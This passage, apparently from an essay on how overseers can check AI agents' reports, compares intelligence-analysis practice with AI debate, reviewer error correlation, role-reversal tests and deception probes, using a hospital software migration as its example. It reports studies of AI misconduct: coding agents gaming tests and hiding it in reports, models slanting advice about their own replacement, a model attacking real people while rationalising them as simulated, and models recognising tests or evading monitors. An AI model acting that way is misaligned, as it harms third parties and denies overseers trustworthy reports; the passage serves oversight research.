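| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as a probability. A reader could easily misunderstand "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely," because "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and "unlikely" describes the chance of an attack.

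The scale is too coarse for some of what an AI agent reports. If 500 pairs of edits collide each week and 1 percent of the collisions lose an edit, the hospital loses five edits a week. At 0.01 percent, it loses one every 20 weeks. The first rate would count as "almost no chance," and the scale has no term for the second. A biased writer can also exploit the wide ranges, because a 56 percent chance and a 79 percent chance both count as "likely." An AI agent can produce a number as easily as a word, so it should give the number.

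Numbers also make it possible to keep score. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Suppose an analyst gives ten events an 80 percent chance each, and eight of them happen. The eight hits score 0.04 each and the two misses score 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. If the analyst had said 99 percent every time, the average would have been about 0.196, and at 50 percent it would have been 0.25.

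Honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score. If the true chance is p, a forecast of f scores p(1 − p) + (f − p)² on average, which is lowest when f equals p. But saying 75 percent when you believe 70 adds only 0.0025 to the expected score, and it would take more than 300 such forecasts to distinguish the difference clearly from luck. The Brier score is therefore much better at exposing wild overconfidence than a slight lean in one direction.

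### How good are the forecasts?

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit attached numerical probabilities to its own. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 of these forecasts, made from 2005 to 2011. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Giving every forecast the same probability, the overall rate at which the predicted events happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts were on the correct side of 50 percent for 94 percent of the forecasts.

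The analysts were mainly underconfident. Events they called 75 percent likely happened more often than that, and events they called 25 percent likely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes showed that changing 75 to 90 and 25 to 10, with similar changes elsewhere on the scale, cut the typical gap between stated and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They derived this correction from the same forecasts, so it might help less with new ones. But it illustrates how a reader who compares forecasts with outcomes can correct a consistent error without understanding how the analyst reasons.

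*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), a reply, argues that the questions may have been easy. Over half the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, and 96 percent covered less than a year. A weather forecaster can get a better score in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than in St. Louis, without being more skillful. The Brier score also penalizes false alarms and misses equally, so a forecaster whose only miss was a world war could have an excellent record.

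An AI model's record can also mislead if the test counts only correct answers. Suppose two models each answer 100 factual questions. The first gets 70 right and 27 wrong and declines three. The second gets 65 right and seven wrong and declines 28. The first scores higher, but only 72 percent of the answers it gives are right, compared with 90 percent for the second. The manager, who can't tell a guess from knowledge, is better off with the second. If developers train a model on the test, the scoring also affects how the model behaves. When wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing always improves the model's expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing improves it only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

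In OverclaimBench, agents that left a review unfinished admitted it about a fifth of the time, so O'Neil and colleagues go too far when they write that AI tools never admit to being unsure. Their claim is still a good reason to ask how often a model declines to answer, as well as how often it is right.

### Questions that nobody can score

A good record may show little about the questions that were never scored. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Roughly another 16 percent of the forecasts used words such as "could" and "might" instead of numbers. When they gave each group rough values, the average score was still good, at 0.090 with the first group and 0.097 with the second. In a later study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes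 could turn only 2,013 into probabilities.

Even among honest analysts, calibration varied with the kind of question. The Canadian forecasts were more underconfident on harder subjects and on those more important to policymakers, so a correction based on the easy questions would have been too small for the hard ones.

The difference could be larger for AI agents, because training can correct their answers to the same questions that graders can score. The hospital's agent may have learned from thousands of predictions about whether a program would pass its tests, each of which could be checked within minutes. Nobody could have graded it in the same way on whether lost edits would harm a patient within a year. If it leans toward reassuring answers, training would have removed that habit from its predictions about tests but might have left it in its predictions about patients. A briefer that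 was trying to mislead would also have good reason to be accurate on the questions that someone was scoring.

The manager can partly test the agent's reasoning on the actual question by asking for predictions she can score soon. The agent could predict how many edits will vanish during the first week on a single ward, and she could stop the move if more do. ODNI likewise asks analysts to name signs that would change their judgments. However, one week on one ward can't show how often a rare loss will hurt someone.

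### Explaining a change of view

The last of the four standards requires analysts to say how a major judgment compares with what they published before, and whether new information or different reasoning changed it. ODNI tells them not to use boilerplate. This standard helps a reader who can't follow the analysis, because she can easily see a reversal and ask about it.

An AI agent may not know that its view has changed. A new copy starts without the old one's memory, and two copies can reach different answers from the same files by chance. If someone asks the second copy why it disagrees with the first, it can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the difference. Readers should therefore compare saved reports rather than rely on the agent's account of what changed. If Monday's report gives a loss rate of one in 2,000 edits and Friday's gives one in 20,000, an engineer can check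 the transcripts for a new test or a changed setting. If there is neither, the manager should treat the change as chance and use the higher loss rate until someone explains the difference.

The saved reports also need to include unsent ones, in case a director reruns the agent until it gives a convenient answer. If each run has a 20 percent chance of concluding that the hospital is ready, five runs have a 67 percent chance of producing that answer at least once. The manager would then receive a report that agreed with its evidence and described no change of view, and she would need to see the other four to know how little weight to give it.

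## Does a second opinion help when both briefers are AI systems?

The manager could ask a different AI agent to review the first one's page. Intelligence agencies get second opinions in several ways. An agency that disagrees with a joint estimate can record its dissent and its reasons in the text. A devil's advocate argues against the favored view, whether or not they believe the argument. Competing teams study the same evidence separately, and a reader compares their conclusions.

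These practices can fail because nobody acts on a good dissent, or because the second opinion is worse than the first. American intelligence has a well-known example of each.

### The dissents on Iraq

In October 2002, a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies wrongly said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. The main evidence was high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies, led by the CIA, thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State and Energy departments thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets, as Iraq claimed, and the estimate recorded their dissent.

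Wald (2006) served on the presidential commission that investigated the estimate. In *Analysts and Policymakers*, she writes that the phrase "most agencies believe" hid from readers that these dissenters knew the most about the subject. The Energy Department had the expertise on centrifuges, and the Air Force, which dissented about the purpose of Iraq's drones, had the expertise on aircraft.

A count of agencies can point the wrong way. Suppose a specialist agency is right about centrifuges 90 percent of the time, three others are right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the specialist disagrees with all three and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the specialist is right is

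(0.9 × 0.4³) / (0.9 × 0.4³ + 0.1 × 0.6³),

or about 73 percent, although it has lost the vote three to one.

Although the Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory, it still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Participants told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department dissented on the main question of whether Iraq was rebuilding the program. The public version of the estimate then dropped 15 of the original's 40 caveats.

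Recorded dissent also couldn't expose an assumption that nobody disputed. The agencies all took it for granted that Saddam Hussein was secretly restoring his weapons. According to Wald, no one seriously considered that he might have destroyed them and wanted his neighbors to think he hadn't. The agencies also shared bad evidence. Their judgment on biological weapons relied mainly on an informant known as Curveball, who had invented his story. A second source seemed to confirm it, but he was also a fabricator.

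### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outsiders, which became known as Team B, write their own assessment of the Soviet Union's strategic aims. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the president's outside intelligence advisers wanted a second opinion because they already believed that official estimates understated Soviet progress.

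Team B's forecasts were poor. In the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, Lawrence Korb writes that the team expected that by 1984 the Soviets would have 500 Backfire bombers able to reach the United States, but they had deployed only 235. The team was right that the CIA's estimates were flawed, but a 1989 review found that those estimates had substantially exaggerated the Soviet threat, so Team B had pushed them further in the wrong direction.

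The Senate committee didn't judge which side was right about the Soviets, but Korb says it found the choice of members politically lopsided. Several members, including the team's leader, Richard Pipes, also had a cause to promote. Weeks after the team reported, they helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, according to *Remembering Team B*, published by the Militarist Monitor, a critic of such groups. If a team would have reported a greater threat whatever the evidence showed, its report gives the reader no reason to change her mind.

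Some of Team B's criticism of method may still have been useful. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints part of the report, argues that some of the faults Team B described weaken American assessments today. One was the habit of looking at each Soviet weapons program in isolation.

These two cases can't show whether second opinions improve accuracy on average. In one, the dissenters were more accurate but had little influence, while in the other, the less accurate team had a good deal of influence. Intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts, so they can't easily compare the accuracy of estimates made with and without a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that people produced more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone play devil's advocate. That experiment tested problem-solving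 in a laboratory, not intelligence forecasting.

### Two advisers before one judge

Experiments with AI advisers can measure accuracy directly, because the researchers know the right answers. In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer to a less expert judge. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Debate resembles devil's advocacy, because an adviser may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Supporters of debate hope lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the adviser with the right answer will usually win.

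Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared AI debate with advice from a single AI in five experiments with 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, saw the arguments, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments. In the consultancy, one copy defended whichever statement the researchers had assigned it.

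| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate, judged by individuals | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Every question had two options, so guessing would score 50 percent on average. The individual debate judges started lower, at 41.3 percent. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic, which made the false statement more tempting. Switching to random guessing would have raised the judges' score to 50 percent, which is more than half of the gain.

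The percentages correspond to 38 of 92 judges answering correctly before the debate and 53 afterward. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, 53 or more would have been right about one time in 11. The study therefore gives good evidence that debate moved people away from mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that individual judges could then do better than chance.

The weighted vote, which counted confident judges more heavily, did best. Across the debate experiments, 75 percent of judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61 percent of all judges. Groups that discussed the debate did not become more accurate, with 63 percent of people right before the discussion and 62 percent after. A hospital could apply these findings by having several managers judge the arguments and record their votes before they talk.

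The consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. The hospital manager is in much the same position, with one page from one agent. But the researchers made the adviser defend a false statement half the time, and the manager's agent may be right far more often. The result shows how poorly people recognized a bad argument from a single adviser, but not how often a real agent would make one.

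Debate may also help with the easier of the manager's two problems. Carro and colleagues suggest that it works best when it gives judges information they lack. In earlier experiments, debate did better than a single adviser when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were less consistent when everyone had the same material. This suggests that debate helps more when the judge has less information than the advisers than when the judge is less capable than they are. If a second agent argued against the move, the manager would probably hear about the missing allergy notes, but she still might not be able to tell which agent was right about the timing tests.

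### Advisers who look for agreement

Some researchers think the advisers should try to settle the question themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, proposed the following procedure for two AI advisers that start with different answers:

1. Each adviser explains its answer.
2. After reading the other's argument, each looks for the crux, the claim or step that causes the disagreement.
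3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They continue until they agree or run out of turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

On difficult questions from three expert-level tests, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this procedure and 49.2 percent with debate. Debate did no better than picking an adviser at random, which would have given the right answer half the time because exactly one of the two advisers started with it.

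A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. Let T be how often the advisers agree on the truth, W how often they agree on the wrong answer, and D how often they fail to agree. Suppose the judge accepts any agreement and guesses when there is none. Because T, W and D add up to 1, the judge's accuracy is

T + D/2 = 1/2 + (T − W)/2.

A score of 62.1 percent would mean that the advisers agreed on the right answer about 24 percentage points more often than on the wrong one. The formula doesn't include the judge's own ability. This is good news for a reader who is less capable than the advisers, but it means that she depends on them to move toward the truth.

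Jiang and colleagues state the assumption that the advisers broadly follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that both their method and debate are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest. If two agents both had the goal of making the hospital move go ahead, they could easily agree that it was safe.

If the agents are honest, their disagreement may depend on something the manager can judge, such as whether edits arrive evenly through the day. She could then settle it without following the rest of the analysis.

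### When the judge is another AI model

A hospital with hundreds of agents couldn't have a manager judge every disagreement, so it might use a cheaper AI model instead. Results for AI judges are mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent when the researchers had given it no false beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72 to 48 percent.

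Elasky and colleagues used a different form of debate, in which a critic is free to agree or disagree with the first model's answer. In the three model pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the kind of error a hospital would most want to reduce.

The judge's behavior mattered as well as the critic's ability. In the successful pairings, the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, it did much less checking once the critic had spoken and tended to summarize the disagreement instead. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge gains evidence by working through that input but not by merely noting the objection.

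One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The hospital could therefore ask a second agent for one critique and have an engineer or a program check its specific claims. This would cost less than a long debate and give the manager less to read.

### When both reviewers miss the same fault

Carro and colleagues assigned one adviser in each debate to argue for the truth, and Jiang and colleagues chose questions that one adviser had answered correctly. The manager can't be sure that either agent is right, and if both make the same mistake, they have nothing to debate. The judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues faced the same problem, because a critic could agree with a wrong answer.

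Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they always miss the same faults, both miss 20 percent and the second review adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the first and second reviewers miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For two reviewers who each miss 20 percent, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

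| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.56 | 13% |
| 1 | 20% |

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers to each of 400 prompts. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

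If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much independent information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

judges whose errors are unrelated. For these three models, that comes to 1.4. Choosing the better answer is a different task from reviewing a hospital's software, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

### What a different developer adds

The three models came from three different companies, but their errors were evidently not independent. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models and found that errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Google models. Hill and Blair's proposal to trust military plans when several independently built AI systems agree on them therefore offers less protection than it seems to.

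Using the same model for both jobs creates another problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced it, even though nobody told it who had written the answer.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 percent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. A lighter outside model did no better than the original one.

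A second reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. It rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent when the researchers used another method to read the judgments.

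If two reviewers from the same family each miss 20 percent of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, then 9.8 percent of faults get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second reviewer with one that misses only 10 percent of faults reduces it to 6.3 percent.

Large differences in ability make errors less alike. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and much weaker downloadable ones correlated at only 0.07, partly because the weaker models made many more mistakes. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the amount of independent information, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

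Different training runs may not help much either. Two copies of a small model, given the same further training from different random starting points, made errors that correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. Errors from different models in that comparison correlated at 0.24 on average.

### Why more reviewers may not help

Even in a larger panel, all the models can still be wrong on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. Any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote, must also fail on those 17. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about half as many complete failures, so anyone who measured only pairs would have underestimated the risk.

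*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

Shared errors can also spread when AI reviewers discuss a question. In the panels that Carro and colleagues built from copies of one model, discussion slightly lowered accuracy. Judges in the minority gave up their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In seven-member panels that used several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Each judge on those panels also had a different fictional personality, so the mix of models alone may not explain the gain.

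Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. In Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues' *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared two versions of a machine learning experiment, one with a planted flaw. Three leading models from different developers all failed on the same 290 of 1,858 pairs. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared about 53 at most. But when people checked a sample of the pairs that all three had failed, they found a clear and important flaw in only 66 percent. Applying that rate to the 290 would leave about 190 shared failures, still far more than chance would produce.

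The task is similar to reviewing the hospital's timing tests. One kind of planted flaw removed the situation in which the thing being tested would matter, as the agent did by spreading the edits evenly through the day. Models often noticed the relevant detail but excused it because the design was specific or followed common practice.

They did better when the researchers told them that one version contained a flaw, and better still when also told what kind of flaw it was. This supports making a second agent the devil's advocate. The manager could ask it to assume that the timing tests are misleading and find the most likely reason. In the experiment, though, there was a flaw to find. If the tests are sound, an agent given the same instruction might invent a problem, so someone would have to check its claim.

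### What shared evidence hides

The study closest to intelligence forecasting is *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been settled. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, but some of the answers may have been in their training data. Error correlation also overstates how similarly forecasters reason, because some of the error comes from outcomes that none of them could have known. For example, two forecasters who both give every event a 70 percent chance are off by the same amount each time, even if they reached 70 percent in different ways.

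Forecasters and reviewers who see the same evidence can also make the same mistake without having the same flaw in their reasoning. The American agencies thought activity had increased at suspected chemical weapons sites in Iraq. Wald reports that the apparent increase was probably due at least partly to photographing the sites more often. A second analyst with the same photographs could easily have drawn the same conclusion.

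The hospital's agents could make this mistake about the timing tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the test data doesn't show a serious fault, so everyone who relies on it misses the fault. Otherwise, each AI reviewer independently has a 20 percent chance of missing it. One reviewer then misses the fault 28 percent of the time, two both miss it 13.6 percent of the time, and three all miss it 10.7 percent of the time. Adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 10 percent.

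A nurse who watches the new system during a shift change doesn't rely on the test data. Even if she misses the fault half the time, adding her to the first two AI reviewers would cut the chance that everyone misses it from 13.6 to 6.8 percent. She would help more than a third AI reviewer that is much better than she is at reading test results.

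## What can be checked in an AI agent that cannot be checked in a human analyst?

With an AI agent, an overseer can come close to doing three things that nobody can do with a human analyst: erase the memory of an earlier answer, present the same evidence with the opposite interest at stake, and replay the process that led to a judgment. An analyst who is asked the same question twice remembers the first answer and will probably defend it. A developer can also examine the agent's internal activity while it writes.

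### Asking many copies

The hospital's engineer can save the agent's work just before it writes its page, start ten copies from that point, and have each one write a page from the same 40 findings without access to the other pages. If all ten pages mention the allergy notes but only four mention the vanishing edits, then whether the manager would hear about the edits was largely chance.

If an agent includes a finding with probability s, the chance that it appears on at least one of n pages is

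1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If the agent mentions a finding one time in five, having it write ten pages instead of one raises the chance that the finding appears at least once from 20 percent to 89 percent. A program can list every finding that appears on any of the pages, so the manager doesn't have to read all ten. But extra pages don't help if the agent leaves a finding out every time, so repetition is much better at exposing careless omissions than consistent ones.

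The engineer can also ask each copy of the agent how often edits will vanish. If the answers vary widely, the figure on the manager's page is little better than a guess. If they agree, the agent's judgment is consistent but could still be wrong, because every copy relies on the same unrealistic timing tests.

Changing the question can reveal more than repeating it. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding whether a model's answer should change, then varying the wording or the pressure on the model. "Is the hospital ready?" and "Should the hospital wait?" should get opposite answers. If the engineer alters the test records so that the edits cluster at seven in the morning, the agent's estimate of lost edits should rise. If it doesn't, the agent isn't basing its estimate on the evidence it cites. An unexpected answer is only grounds for looking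 further, since the agent may have changed its judgment for a good reason.

### Reversing the agent's interest

In the role-reversal tests by Migliarini and colleagues, many models gave different advice about replacing an AI system depending on which system they were told they were. The hospital can adapt this method by having the engineer give the same 40 findings to two groups of 20 copies. The engineer tells the first group that they prepared the move and that the hospital will keep using them if it goes ahead. The engineer tells the second group that a rival system prepared the move and that the hospital will start using them if the move doesn't go ahead.

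Suppose 16 copies in the first group recommend the move and only nine in the second do. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so the engineer should run more copies, which costs little. If the gap persists, the agent's advice depends partly on its interest. The manager still wouldn't know which group was closer to the truth, but a third group with no role would give her a reference point. If 15 of its 20 copies also recommended the move, most of the bias would be in the second group, and the original advice might be sound.

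Even if both groups gave the same advice, the agent could still have a bias that stays the same in every role, such as a habit of writing reassuring reports. The agent might also recognize its own work whatever the engineer tells it, as the models that checked answers about medical images seemed to do. Because the test starts with the 40 findings, it can't reveal a bias in which tests the agent chose to run.

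### Searching the complete record

Senate staff needed years to read the CIA's records of its interrogations, and the agency had already destroyed the videotapes. AI agents can leave a far more complete record, which software can search much faster.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but an AI agent helping with the search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found no other case as serious as these four. The first search shows that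 even a huge record can give false reassurance if part of it goes unsearched. Claude may also share blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

The record is also useful only if the agent can't alter it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 7 percent of transcripts contained faked tool calls. The hospital should therefore use separate software to record what the agent does, and give the agent no access to that record.

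### Reasoning written before the report

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can show what a model had noticed by the time it wrote its report. Suppose the hospital's agent reports 12,000 record comparisons when it made only 9,000. If its reasoning includes "the program stopped at 9,000," a miscount is much less likely.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* examined 467 cases in which coding agents cheated when a test conflicted with the written specification. In 454 of them, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning. In 161 the agent called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. The agents were less open in their reports to users. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 cases and disclosed the conflict at least partly in 63, but in 32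 it recognized the conflict and didn't disclose it.

A larger comparison, *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covered 44 model versions. After correcting for errors in its automatic count, it estimated that agents mentioned the faulty test in about 83 percent of final reports when they had not cheated, and in about 51 percent when they had.

A model's written reasoning may not match what it does, and may not be available to check. Xiao and colleagues cite a security task in which a Qwen model tried to upload data to an outside system after its reasoning had described replying without tools. Some AI companies give customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Xiao and colleagues accept only the original reasoning text as direct evidence of what a model judged to be true. Without enough evidence of that judgment, they would call a false report inaccurate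 and leave open whether it was dishonest.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

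During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters. To find out whether this belief explained its behavior, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a method that no one could apply to a person:

1. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and summarized its work so far. Software routinely makes such summaries when a task becomes too long for a model to handle all at once.
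2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They had the model continue the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

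With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

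Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that its target was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning. Similarly, a preferred conclusion seems to have shaped how the CIA economists read the evidence on the Sihanoukville shipments.

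This makes written reasoning a less reliable check, because a monitor that reads it will find an apparent justification. Järviniemi and colleagues say that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in one of the company's own incidents.

The hospital manager therefore shouldn't treat a good answer as evidence of good conduct. When asked, a copy of her agent might say that nobody has tested the morning shift change and that a lost allergy note could kill a patient. The copy finishing the job might still write that the hospital is ready. If she sees both statements, she has a strong reason to stop the move. Questioning copies saved at different stages would also help, because as the task went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

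Asking the agent whether it would slant a report would be much less useful. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read abstract descriptions of situations and predicted how they would behave. Their predictions had almost no correlation with their behavior (0.04), and they understated their harmful behavior. Asking them to choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22, which is still weak.

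### Models that recognize a test

An analyst usually knows when they are being inspected, but a model may have to infer it. Newer models seem to make that inference more often. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

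The later Claude models look much safer, but they also more often suspected that the exercise was a test of whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test.

In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers left the model out of their reconstruction of the July incident because they couldn't interpret its behavior.

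The hospital can make its own tests harder to recognize by using real records and ordinary requests. But a role-reversed prompt still contains an invented fact, and a capable agent might notice that the supposed rival appears nowhere in the files. If both groups of copies then give the same careful advice, the manager can't be sure that her agent would also give it when it isn't being tested.

### Reading a model's internal activity

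Like AlphaZero, a language model turns its input into long lists of numbers as it works. A probe is a small program that tries to read one fact from those numbers, such as whether the model is stating a falsehood. In the simplest kind, if h is the list of numbers at some point in the model, the probe calculates a score

s = w · h + b

and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Here w gives each number in the list a weight, and b is a constant.

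The probe gets its weights from examples with known answers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect deception, labels each falsehood y = 1 and everything else y = −1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ)

while leaving the model itself unchanged. If a falsehood gets a score of 2, it adds about 0.13 to the total. If a true statement gets the same score, it adds about 2.13, so training pushes its score down. Without the labels, there would be no way to tell which of the two was the mistake.

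Pradhan and colleagues forced each model to choose a side on contested questions and used those choices as labels. They therefore knew whether a model agreed with a user before it replied. On public policy, Ministral 14B followed users' opinions almost perfectly, so its replies gave little sign of its own opinion. A probe still identified the side it had chosen with 0.88 accuracy, compared with a baseline of 0.53. The researchers kept all versions of a question together when splitting the data, so they never tested a probe on a question it was trained on.

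They also tested whether the internal signal affected the advice. When they pushed the model's activity away from its own side, the advice reversed in two of the three models they could examine. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favor the model's own side, Qwen's average fell from 1.29 to −1.76. A random push of the same size didn't reverse the advice. When the researchers asked a model to argue for an assigned side, even the targeted push made almost no difference, so a probe can detect an opinion that isn't affecting the reply.

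For that reason alone, a similar probe couldn't tell the hospital manager whether her page was biased. The agent might favor the move and still write a fair summary. To train a probe for biased summaries, the hospital would need many summaries of real decisions that it already knew to be fair or slanted. It has none, and labeling them would require the careful review that the probe is meant to replace. Outsiders also can't probe the closed models that many AI companies sell, so all three models that Pradhan and colleagues examined are ones anyone can download.

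Researchers could create examples by telling a model to deceive, but a probe trained on those may fail on deception that the model learned in another way. Probes are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions have scored from 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. In another study it cites, four models were trained further with rewards unrelated to the probes. The probes' average AUROC then fell to 0.376, worse than guessing, on subjects they had not been trained on.

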